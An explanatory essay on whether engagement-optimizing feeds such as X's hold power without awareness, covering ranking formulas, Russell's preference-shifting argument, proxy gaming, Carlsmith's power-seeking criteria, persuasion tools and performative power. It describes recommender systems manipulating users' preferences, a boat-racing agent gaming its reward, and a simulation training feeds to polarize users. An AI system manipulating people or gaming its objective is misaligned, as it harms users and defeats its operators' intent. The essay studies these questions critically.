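# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems and the Question of Power Without Awareness

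## How engagement ranking works, and what power without awareness would mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the videos on YouTube's home page or the posts on Instagram. On social and video platforms, its output is called a feed. The operator, the company that owns, trains and deploys the system, usually tunes it to raise engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces the technique to Amazon in the late 1990s and Netflix in 2000, and notes that social platforms adopted it only in the 2010s.

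Operators have broader goals than engagement, such as earning advertising revenue and keeping users coming back. Narayanan points out that these goals don't help a program decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Operators came to use engagement as a proxy because a click or a pause can be recorded within seconds and tied to a specific post.

Much of the writing about dangerous AI concerns future systems that might seek power on purpose. Some writers on AI risk argue that feeds already steer the attention, tastes and politics of billions of people, even though the software contains no representation of steering them. Others say the companies hold the power, or doubt that feeds steer people much. Judging between these views requires knowing what the software computes, which parts people decide, and what counts as power.

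### One feed request

Suppose Ana opens X (formerly Twitter). The system first fetches what X has recorded about her: the posts she recently liked, replied to or shared, and the accounts she follows. Then it gathers candidate posts. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, one source supplies recent posts from accounts Ana follows, and another searches posts by everyone else. For that search, one neural network turns Ana's history into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network turns each post into another. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

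Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the company's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and estimated that the system retrieves about 1,700 posts per request. Filters remove duplicates, posts Ana has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked. The 2025 version also removes posts more than 48 hours old.

The ranking model then takes Ana's history and a candidate post and predicts how likely she is to take each of several actions. X lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. Engineers on Google Discover, the news feed in Google's mobile products, describe a model that predicts eleven in *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026). In Narayanan's simplified account, the model estimates how people similar to Ana responded to posts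 similar to this one. The predictions depend mostly on past behavior. By his rough count, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos.

The system then has to turn fifteen probabilities into one number, and it does this with a weighted sum:

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here $c$ is a candidate post, $p_j(c)$ is the predicted probability of response $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight the operator gives that response. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by the Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues, reports that Instagram Feed uses the same form, though some of its terms are quantities such as expected viewing time rather than probabilities. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest's engineers write that the weight on each action depends on "business need".

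Operators use many terms because relying on a single one causes problems. The Discover engineers warn that a model built mainly around clicks may favor clickbait, and YouTube replaced click-through rate with expected watch time in 2012 after the old target had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. Multiple terms can conflict, however. On Discover, a change that raises clicks can also worsen the predictions of which items users will dismiss. The choice of terms also matters. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the formula Twitter released in 2023 gave heavy weight to predicted negative feedback and apparently had no term for lingering over a post. X's 2026 list includes a term for lingering.

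X then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, so that one person does not fill the screen. In the 2025 code, the default settings multiply a post's score by 0.75 if Ana does not follow its author and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, which leaves a stranger's reply with about 56% of its original score. The system sorts the remaining posts, inserts advertisements and sends Ana her feed.

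As Ana scrolls, the system logs which posts it showed her and whether and how she responded to each, and these logs become training data. LinkedIn's engineers report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) that their existing ranking model learns from records of posts shown, including only a random tenth of those that drew no click. They first train it on three weeks of feed data, then update it every day. So tomorrow's model learns from Ana's responses to the posts today's model showed her, but there is no record of how she would have responded to the posts it left out.

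In the standard design, training adjusts the model until its predictions match what people did. If 2% of viewers comment on a certain kind of post, the correct prediction is 2%, and training does not reward the model for causing more comments. The push for engagement comes from the weights given to each predicted response and from sorting posts so that the highest score comes first. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each response is worth.

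At Instagram, an automated search tunes the weights against a few company metrics, and staff try every new term in an A/B test. These tests are randomized comparisons on live users, and in effect they select among versions of the feed. Chen and colleagues write that a new term is a configuration change that ships within hours. The phrase "engagement optimizer" therefore fits the whole ranking policy (the learned rule that turns a user and a set of items into an ordered list), along with the staff and tests around it, better than the model within it.

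### Two posts and one weight

An example with invented numbers shows how much a weight can affect a ranking. Ana's candidates include a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's angry post about parking charges in her town. The model predicts that the photograph will draw likes, and that the parking post will draw comments but also lead some people to hide it.

| Response | Weight | Holiday photograph | Parking post |
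|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Share | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hide | −10 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| **Score** | | **0.26** | **0.17** |

The photograph scores 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.26. The parking post scores 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.17, so the photograph goes first. Suppose someone at the company decides that comments are a sign of lively conversation and raises their weight from 4 to 10. The photograph's score rises to 0.32 and the parking post's to 0.41, so the parking post now goes first. At a comment weight of 7, the two posts tie at 0.29.

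The model did not change between the two orderings. It made the same forecasts about the same person, and they may have been right both times. Whoever changed the weight may not have thought about parking, anger or Ana.

Platforms have changed their real weights by comparable amounts. Li and Gao give X's 2023 values as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. X's published weights of August 2026 cut the reply value to 5.0. Narayanan reports from leaked documents that a formula Facebook introduced in 2018 counted a reshare as thirty likes. The company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, but it kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second formula favored a different kind of provocation, since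 divisive posts reliably get comments, though he adds that only further internal documents could settle the question.

Changing the weights does not always change the ranking much, however. When Li and Gao applied X's 2026 weights to their own reconstruction of the 2023 system, using posts from the 2024 US election, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one. Posts that people like are often posts they also reply to, and in that case most choices of weights produce roughly the same order. The two posts on Ana's screen swapped places because they drew such different mixes of responses.

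### What the model represents

An engagement-ranking model represents users, items and likely responses, and its representation of a user can be more detailed than anyone planned. Some years ago, Netflix subscribers complained that the service seemed to choose thumbnails by race, showing Black viewers an image of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, since viewing habits differ enough between groups for a model to reconstruct something like race from viewing records alone. A model can presumably infer political leaning in the same way, wherever it affects what people click.

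The model normally has no representation of its own effect on the user. It predicts how likely Ana is to like a post if it appears, but not what she would have done without the post or how a month of such posts might change what she enjoys. Instagram's engineers found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the model's like predictions and each viewer's own past rate of liking, which means that much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. They added a second term for how far a post exceeds a baseline such as the viewer's usual rate, but they write that they make no causal claim for it.

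The published designs also have no input for the company's revenue, rivals or regulators, or for the possibility that staff will soon replace the model.

In an audit of X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found that it can use Grok, the company's language model, to label each post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and they found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it. But the system can also log how many posts of each leaning a given viewer received, and the code does not show where those logs go. A company may thus hold political information that its ranking model never receives explicitly.

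This describes what designers put into these models and train them to predict. It does not rule out that a large network has learned something more, and the production model that scores posts is not in the 2025 release. Some operators also depart from the standard design by training on engagement over longer periods. Rankers and language models are becoming less distinct as well. X has adapted Grok's network design for its ranker, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is working on merging language models with its recommenders.

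### Influence, power and awareness

Influence here means any causal effect on what people attend to, want, believe or do, so even a heat wave or a catchy song has it. Power is a lasting capacity to bring about outcomes, including against resistance. A feed that shows one post to a million people has influenced them. If a change of ranking can determine whether whole categories of publisher succeed or fail, this year and next, whatever the publishers do about it, then there is power somewhere. Narayanan describes something close to this when he warns that a single change to an algorithm could wipe out a creator's audience at any time. One point in dispute is whether power also needs a holder with aims.

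The best-known account of how AI might come to hold power concerns systems that understand what power is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Its argument concerns systems that combine three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

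A standard ranking model meets Carlsmith's capability condition only partly at best. It sorts 1,700 posts afresh for every user at every visit, which no human staff could do, but Carlsmith's examples of capability include persuasion, not sorting posts. A ranker writes no arguments. It picks among things other people made, and picks rather badly for any one person. According to Narayanan, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and only a little over 5% on TikTok. He thinks such systems are accurate in the aggregate, and that this accuracy gives them their force and sometimes makes them dangerous.

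The model also lacks agentic planning, since it makes forecasts and does not choose among courses of action. The full ranking policy is harder to classify. It predicts the responses to each post and puts the best-scoring posts on top. Carlsmith allows that a planner may plan for a single action, so one could call the policy a planner that looks one step ahead. That seems generous, because it scores posts mostly one at a time, from correlations, but it is closer to planning than the thermostat, which Carlsmith gives as a clear non-planner.

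A standard ranker clearly lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system's models could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans but models only the game, and a ranker models only how people respond to posts.

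Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe therefore does not apply to feeds, because it concerns systems that seek power when their plans show that power would help. Carlsmith is also fairly relaxed about systems that do not seek power, because the power they already have limits the harm they can do, and they will not try to keep it when people step in. Both reasons may be weaker for feeds. A feed might already have a great deal of power, and the people who could step in might have their own reasons to leave it running. Power without awareness would be a lasting ability to influence outcomes in a system that has no representation of that ability.

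There are three competing answers to whether feeds have power without awareness. One is that they gained power without anyone planning it. Operators kept whichever versions held attention and gave them more of the screen. Publishers, politicians and users now adapt to the resulting power, though the software has no representation of it.

Another view is that the companies hold the power. On this view, people choose the weights, sell users' attention and can switch the model off, so the ranker has no more power of its own than a printing press, and calling it a blind machine excuses its owners.

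The remaining answer is that feeds have little influence of their own. On this view, people mostly get what they would have looked for anyway, and it is easy to mistake a system that predicts their habits well for one that controls them.

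## The case that feeds gained power blindly

The argument that feeds gained power without anyone planning it works like the argument that natural selection can produce an eye without a designer. Some process keeps the variants that work, and after many rounds the result looks planned. In this case the steps are roughly these:

1. The operator picks an objective that counts engagement and has no term for what happens to the user afterwards.
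2. Training, A/B tests and engineers keep whatever raises the count. Nobody needs to know why a change worked.
3. Users can change. What they watch this month affects what they will want to watch next month.
4. Some of those changes raise engagement. The process therefore tends to keep ranking policies that bring them about, although nobody asked for this and no part of the software represents it.
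5. The same policies serve billions of people, and the money they earn makes operators reluctant to give them up. So the influence is large and it lasts.

### Russell and the predictable user

The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping machines under human control, he argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks does better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by the obvious method of showing them things they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

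A hypothetical example shows how an app could gain clicks by making a user more predictable. Ana opens an app once an evening and sees one post, which she clicks if it suits her mood. On 40 evenings in a hundred she wants cooking, on 30 politics and on 30 gardening, and nothing in her history shows which evening is which. The app does best by always showing cooking, which earns 40 clicks. Now suppose that a hundred evenings of political posts would turn Ana into someone who wants politics on 80 evenings in a hundred. The app would lose at most 10 clicks over the first hundred evenings and gain 40 in every hundred after that. Ana would be no more interested in her phone than before, so the gain would come only from her choices being easier to predict.

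A policy that optimizes only for tonight's click never makes the switch, because cooking is more likely to get a click tonight, but a policy trained on a year of clicks might. Russell was describing the second kind when he told a World Economic Forum podcast, soon after giving the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, that the system learns which item to send next to get the most clicks in the long run. Each nudge is small, he said, but a user may receive hundreds a day. Standard rankers predict only the immediate response to each post, so his account fits some feeds much better than others.

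In the same interview, Russell described something very close to power without awareness. He said the system has no information that human beings exist, treats each person as "simply a click history", and has no explicit objective to radicalize anyone. He called polarization a by-product and gave the companies some benefit of the doubt about their intentions. He said the by-product might last because an algorithm that earns billions creates pressure not to change it, whether or not anyone at the company is conscious of that pressure. But the process he described is not entirely blind, because clickbait and disinformation producers noticed how quickly feeds could move people and used this for their own purposes.

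In *Human Compatible*, Russell lists political consequences that include the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract on which democracies rest, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He allows only that the code had "a helping hand from some humans". In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that recommender systems have "more power over human cognitive intake than any dictator in history". He expected more polarization as a result, even though he considered the algorithms "entirely neutral".

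Russell's confidence in the claim varies by occasion. On the podcast he said that nobody outside the companies knows the answer, because the companies keep the records of trillions of weekly interactions private, and that the available evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In the July testimony he based the claim on theory and simulations, citing a paper he had co-written. That paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), argues that long-horizon training gives a system an incentive to shift preferences. In December he told a Senate forum, without hedging, that feeds learn to manipulate people and polarize societies (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He gave them as an early example of the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues a badly specified goal.

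The link between predictability and extremism has even less support. In the July testimony, Russell justifies it by appealing to "common sense". But someone who watches nothing but cricket is also very predictable. If the argument works, it most directly implies that feeds narrow people's tastes, and they would push people toward extreme politics only where that is the easiest way to do so.

One much-repeated observation of YouTube fits the broader reading. In an article on Russell's work, Quanta Magazine reported that a researcher who had watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies then got recommendations for white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Videos about vegetarianism also led her to videos about veganism, and jogging led to ultramarathons. YouTube seems to pull people toward stronger versions of whatever they already watch. But this is one person's account of what YouTube offered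 her, so it is weak evidence about whether the recommendations changed what anyone wanted.

### Possible in principle, but is it happening?

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username zdgroff, Freitas-Groff (2021) quoted the passage from *Human Compatible* and asked what supported it. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but doubted that current systems did. Making people more predictable seemed hard, and any gain from it would probably be lost in random noise and the larger gain from showing people what they already want to click.

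Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. If YouTube introduces someone to a new channel, their next few clicks may become easy to forecast, but perhaps only because they now know the channel exists, not because their preferences have changed.

The most damaging reply to Russell came from a commenter called reallyeli, who offered the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks gives them more of it. Suppose Ana, in the invented case, has a neighbor, Ben, who already wants politics on 40 evenings and cooking on 30. The app shows Ben politics because it is his favorite, and after a hundred evenings he wants it on 80. Ana and Ben end up alike, but the app gave up clicks at the start only with Ana, so only Ana's change explains what the app did. reallyeli proposed a test along these lines, in which the algorithm chooses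 between an item that people are likely to click and a less clickable one that leaves those who do click more polarized.

Another commenter, Sam Clarke, objected to asking whether an algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". Clarke argued that if changing users helps a model do well in training, training will favor models that change users, regardless of intention. reallyeli agreed to drop the word but still asked whether training would pick a model that shows extreme posts if those posts did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme posts get clicks right away.

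Ozzie Gooen argued that recommender systems can transform people by sending them to news channels, since many people have stories of relatives whom Fox News transformed. Freitas-Groff replied that this probably takes prolonged exposure. An algorithm would have to recommend many videos to provide it, and the clicks on those videos would affect its score far more than any later change in the viewer. Gooen answered that people do spend a great deal of time on YouTube, and that information and preferences are hard to separate, as in disagreements over abortion. He conceded that his account differed from Russell's, because in his own the media change people and the feed only determines which media they see.

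The most technical answer cited a Facebook paper on using deep reinforcement learning, which can account for later rewards, to decide when to send notifications. The commenter became more worried after reading it, but could not tell whether a method based only on users' immediate responses would have done just as well. Nobody in the thread offered a measurement of users becoming more predictable. Freitas-Groff sketched an experiment that would give one group a recommender system, withhold it from another, and compare how predictable the two were in the same setting, but suspected it would find no difference.

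Freitas-Groff's doubts seriously weaken Russell's mechanism, at least as a description of feeds in 2021, but they weaken the general argument much less. If a system shows people extreme posts because those posts get clicks, and the posts make some users more extreme, the system has still changed people without anyone planning it. reallyeli described this as a self-reinforcing cycle. It can happen without long-horizon training, as long as users change in response to what they already tend to click.

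### Feeds as proxy gaming

Some writers on AI risk use feeds to make a more modest point that doesn't depend on predictability. In their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss feeds under the heading of proxy gaming. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they give a system a measurable stand-in, and the system finds ways to raise the stand-in that defeat its purpose. Their historical example is Soviet nail factories, which made tiny useless nails when the authorities counted them and giant useless nails when the authorities weighed them.

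Feeds use time spent as a stand-in for value to users. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that systems tuned to increase time spent often select enraging, exaggerated and addictive content, which leads some people to develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs. Like Russell, they expect more capable systems to be better at this.

The factories are an imperfect parallel because their managers presumably knew they were gaming the target. Another of the overview's examples is closer. Researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which boats also score points by hitting targets. It learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same three targets repeatedly and sometimes setting its boat on fire, and it scored more than it could have by finishing the race. A program can do this without representing the difference between scoring and racing.

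Proxy gaming explains how a feed can do something its designers did not want, but it does not explain power, since a boat going in circles can game its proxy without having any. Feeds also have reach. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that future AI systems need not struggle for power if people hand over control little by little and then find that they cannot take it back, which may apply to feeds too.

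Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has popularized the connection between feeds and AI risk. According to Carrigan's *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (2023), he describes social media as humanity's "first contact with AI" and says the harmless-sounding aim of maximizing engagement had huge unintended consequences. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post, he calls social media a "baby AI".

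Recent academic statements of this case are drier and closer to proxy gaming than to Russell. *Functional Misalignment in Human–AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines the gap between engagement and people's reflective welfare, roughly what they would endorse on consideration. It attributes the gap to a bias toward what platforms can observe, to feedback loops, and to effects that emerge only across many users. In new data on this gap, Stanford researchers (2026) found that X's "For You" feed tends to favor posts that conflict with users' stated values over posts that fit them. They point to engagement-based ranking as an explanation, because users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

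That finding supports the claim that engagement is a poor proxy for what people value, but not the claim that feeds change what people value. If anything, it shows that a feed can profit from users whose values don't change, since people have to keep disagreeing with the posts to keep replying to them.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Whether any of this amounts to an AI having power is a separate question. *Persuasion Tools*, an essay that the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2020) marked as speculation, has the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across intellectual tasks generally.) The essay describes six kinds of tool that could change people's minds, from software that analyzes audiences to chatbots and even drugs. One kind is the "feeder", which supplies people's daily information, and Kokotajlo thought most people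 already depended on feeders. When a reader suggested that Facebook's algorithm was already a powerful persuasion tool because it works to persuade people to stay on Facebook, Kokotajlo replied that this was one of the examples he had in mind.

His forecast was fairly mild. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

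Another reader asked why Kokotajlo had called this a takeover, since systems without goals would have no reason to want one. He answered that the phrase "was a mistake in retrospect" and that he no longer remembered why he had written it. But he thought that if an ideology became entrenched and took over the world with the help of AI tools, one could still call that a strange sort of AI takeover. He imagined people who, as a joke, set a persuasion tool to promote making paperclips and try it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it so that their new goal won't fade. Humans do all the planning, yet the world ends up serving a goal that no one held before the tool existed. More realistically, he expected people to use such tools to strengthen their existing beliefs.

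The essay supports the blind-power view only in part, because somebody in these scenarios chooses what the tool will promote, while on that view nobody chooses what feeds promote. The essay makes a reasonable case that software without goals could change what large groups of people want, but the power it describes belongs mostly to the ideologies. One commenter concluded that the subject was not really AI, because any new technology makes some values easier to spread than others, and Kokotajlo agreed.

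### What must be true for the argument to hold

The argument can fail in several places, and its versions don't all need the same things.

- Engagement must come apart from what users would endorse. Otherwise a process that selects for engagement mostly selects for good service.
- The process must favor ranking policies that change people. This can happen because training or testing rewards the later clicks, as Russell claims, or because the posts that get clicks tonight also happen to change the people who click on them.
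- Feeds must change what users want or believe, and not just serve existing tastes or tell people about new things. The effect also has to be large enough to matter beside family, television and events.
- The changes must add up across users. A feed that pushes millions of people in unrelated directions has a great deal of influence but no particular effect on politics. Russell's political conclusions need a push toward extremes, and they need it in enough people to move whole countries.
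- The influence must last when someone tries to reverse it. If an operator could undo it by changing a few weights, and would be willing to, it falls short of power as a lasting capacity.
- The people in charge must not have planned it. Once a company knows what its feed does to people and keeps it running for the money, "blind" is a fair description of the software but no longer of the company.

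## The case that the power belongs to the companies and their market

The rival view holds that the power belongs to the companies that run these systems. A company chose the objective, owns the servers and the records of what users did, collects the advertising revenue, and can change the weights at any time. On this view a feed is an instrument, like a printing press, and its lack of awareness does not mean that no one owns or controls it.

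*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) gives the most careful philosophical defense of this view. Lazar defines power, roughly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He writes about what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines and online marketplaces. He points out that self-interested people build these systems for their own purposes. So when he writes that a system exercises power over its users, he normally means that it enables the people behind it to exercise that power.

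Lazar also argues that this power is unusual. Laws, customs and languages shape everybody's choices, but no single person can rewrite them at will. A matchmaker or a broker can adapt to each client, but has only so many clients. Feeds combine the reach of laws and languages with a broker's ability to adapt to each person, and the head of the company can change how they work for billions of people without anyone else's cooperation. Critics of the power of language or capitalism have always struggled to name somebody who could change it, but Lazar thinks critics of feeds don't have this difficulty. This is a good reply to the comparison with natural selection, which nobody controls.

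In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar warns against treating "the algorithm" as separate from the platform. The company also decides who may post, in what format, how others can respond, and what gets an account banned. He concludes that platforms govern public communication, in that they make, apply and enforce its rules. Narayanan's essay for the Knight Institute supports him on one point, that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas a search engine has to return something that fits the query.

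The companies have made a related claim in court. *First Amendment Governance* recounts how, in the US Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), platforms argued that state laws on content moderation violated their own freedom of expression. The Court decided the case on the requirements for challenging a law as a whole. Moderation also differs from engagement ranking, so a company could claim moderation as its speech and call ranking a neutral service, though that position is awkward if its feed does both. Another law review article, *Amplified Speech*, describes algorithms as the latest stage in a long struggle over the means of reaching an audience, after printing presses, megaphones and broadcasting.

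The instrument view is weakest on foresight, because a company can change a feed without knowing what the change will do. Narayanan simulated how a post spreads through a network when the platform makes users slightly less likely to see it. Cutting that likelihood by 10% barely changed the post's reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The figures are only illustrative. He thinks many of the ills people blame on either users or algorithms come from the interaction between the two. Lazar accepts that the social results never exactly match what the designers intended.

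Lazar makes an exception for AI systems whose decisions materially affect people in ways that their designers and deployers cannot foresee and control. He argues that these systems exercise power themselves. His main example is the language model, which has to interpret its developers' written principles largely on its own. Feeds are a borderline case. Nobody at X knows what a particular user will see, but the engineers know roughly how cutting the weight on replies affects replies in general. Lazar holds that even a system with power of its own is still a tool of its owners, so the exception would not absolve the company.

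### Measuring a company's power

None of this shows how much power there is. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure it. The term comes from "performativity", the tendency of some predictions to change what they predict. For example, a system predicts that Ana will like a video and puts it at the top of her page, and she watches it partly because it is there.

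The definition needs a group of $n$ participants, such as viewers or video makers, and some recorded outcome $z_i$ for each participant $i$. It needs a set $F$ of actions that the company could take now, such as deploying a different ranking model. It also needs a distance $d$, which says how far apart two outcomes are. The average change that an action $f$ would cause is

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i, z_i^f)\big]$$

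where $z_i^f$ is what participant $i$ would do if the company took action $f$. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} C(f)$$

In words, take one possible action, work out how far it would move each person from what they do now, and average over everybody. Do this for every action. The company's power is the average for the action that moves people most. (The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and "sup" is the mathematician's version of "largest".)

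In this invented example, a company can either promote or demote political video for three viewers, and the outcome is how many minutes of it they watch a day.

| Viewer | Now | If promoted | If demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| Chloe | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| **Average change** | | **10** | **15** |

Promoting politics changes Ana's political viewing by 20 minutes, Ben's by 5 and Chloe's by 5, though Chloe watches less because she gets fed up. Demoting it changes their viewing by 5, 30 and 10 minutes. The average change is 10 minutes for promotion and 15 for demotion, so the company's performative power over political viewing is 15 minutes, the larger of the two. If the company can treat each viewer differently, it can promote politics to Ana and demote it for Ben and Chloe, which changes their viewing by 20, 30 and 10 minutes and raises its power to 20.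 Now suppose that Ben can get all the politics he wants from a rival app. Demotion no longer changes his viewing, so its average effect falls to 5 minutes, and without personalization the company has only the 10 minutes it gets from promotion.

The measure counts movement in any direction. With personalization, the average viewer moves by 20 minutes, but political viewing falls by only about 7 minutes per person, because Ana's increase offsets part of the others' decrease. A company could score highly on this measure while having little effect on a country's politics.

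The measure also does not depend on intentions. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator doesn't need to know the company's objective, or whether the company achieves it. A company would get the same score whether it steered people deliberately or by accident. The formula attributes the power to the company because it includes only the company's actions. Someone who believes that feeds gained power blindly could accept every number it produces.

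### Why monopoly raises the measure and competition lowers it

Hardt and colleagues work out the effect of competition in a model where participants change themselves to get a favorable decision, as video makers do when they alter their videos to win recommendations. Suppose a recommendation is worth \$100 a month to a video maker, and her best alternative is worth \$60. She will put up to \$40 of effort a month into whatever the ranking rewards. Without an alternative she would put in up to \$100, which is why monopoly raises the measure. The general bound is

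$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

where $\Delta\gamma$ is the \$40 and $L$ converts effort into the amount of change in her videos. The 2 is there because she may already have moved \$40 worth in one direction, and a new ranking could pull her \$40 worth in the other.

Personalization raises the measure of the company's power because a single rule for everyone leaves some video makers' behavior unchanged. Some already satisfy the rule, and others find it too much work to follow. With a separate rule for each person, the company can demand as much as that person will accept.

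Competition can reduce a platform's performative power to zero. If two platforms are perfect substitutes, video makers go to whichever demands less, so the platforms undercut each other until neither can demand less without losing money. A price war between two sellers of identical goods removes their profits in the same way. Real platforms are far from perfect substitutes, partly because a video maker's followers don't move with her, so this is an extreme case.

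The same paper limits how much a company can gain from Russell's mechanism, in which a feed profits by making people more predictable. It separates learning, which means predicting people as they are, from steering, which means changing them so that they are easier to predict. Adding steering to learning improves a company's results by at most $4L_zP$, where $L_z$ reflects how sensitive its prediction error is to changes in people's behavior. If the company's performative power $P$ is zero, steering gains nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare such a company to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. So if feeds profit from making users more predictable, their operators must have performative power over those users.

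### What the measurements show

Power is defined by the most effective action, so the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues took their bound from an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Showing an advertisement in the top slot rather than the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the second slot's click rate.

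Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran a much better test in *An engine not a camera*. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results when its users searched on Google or Bing, and 85 people ran it between September 2023 and January 2024, producing about 57,000 clicks. When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the share of searches in which people clicked the original top result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. When a one-place demotion was combined with shopping boxes and advertisements, its clicks fell by 66%.

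Whichever result came first got the most clicks, which suggests that position matters a great deal. But Google's first choice got more clicks in the top slot than other results did there, so people were also responding to quality. The participants were acquaintances and others the researchers had approached personally, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

The researchers had in mind a real dispute, in which the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favoring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. If a rival shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of those arrive when it ranks first or second, and an adverse change of layout costs it about 53% of those clicks, then Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.53). The 53% is scaled down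 from a measured 66%. The 80% and 70% are assumptions, although the Commission did report Google shares of up to 82% for such sites.

This is strong evidence that search companies can redirect clicks, and weaker evidence about feeds. Narayanan's point about control suggests that feeds have more room to steer, because no query constrains them. But someone scrolling a feed can easily pass over the first post, and redirecting a click need not change what anyone wants later. Randomized tests of feeds can supply lower bounds in the same way. One example, described in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), is an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users that measured political opinion. Hardt and colleagues add that power in their sense is different from harm, so showing harm takes further argument.

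### Training a feed to manipulate

An owner could also train a feed to deliberately influence people. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), simulates this using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible over time. Sparr gave simulated users a score for their political beliefs and wrote rules for how posts shift it. A post can pull users toward its position or, if it is too hostile to their views, push them away. He then trained recommenders under different rewards, including one meant to polarize the users and one meant to depolarize them.

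The purest form of the company view is that whoever sets the reward chooses the direction, if the same learning method can steer users either way. The simulation can't show that real people would respond as its users did, because Sparr wrote the rules by which those users changed their minds. He says the thesis doesn't prove that anyone is doing this, or that current methods would allow it. An owner would also need an ongoing measure of users' beliefs to train on, and clicks are a poor one.

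An owner who favors a politician can also use the cruder method of telling the engineers to raise that politician's score. Lazar mentions a chief executive who ordered a boost for particular users, and doubts that this counts as amplification by an algorithm. Such an order looks more like an editor choosing what goes on the front page.

### Companies bound by their market

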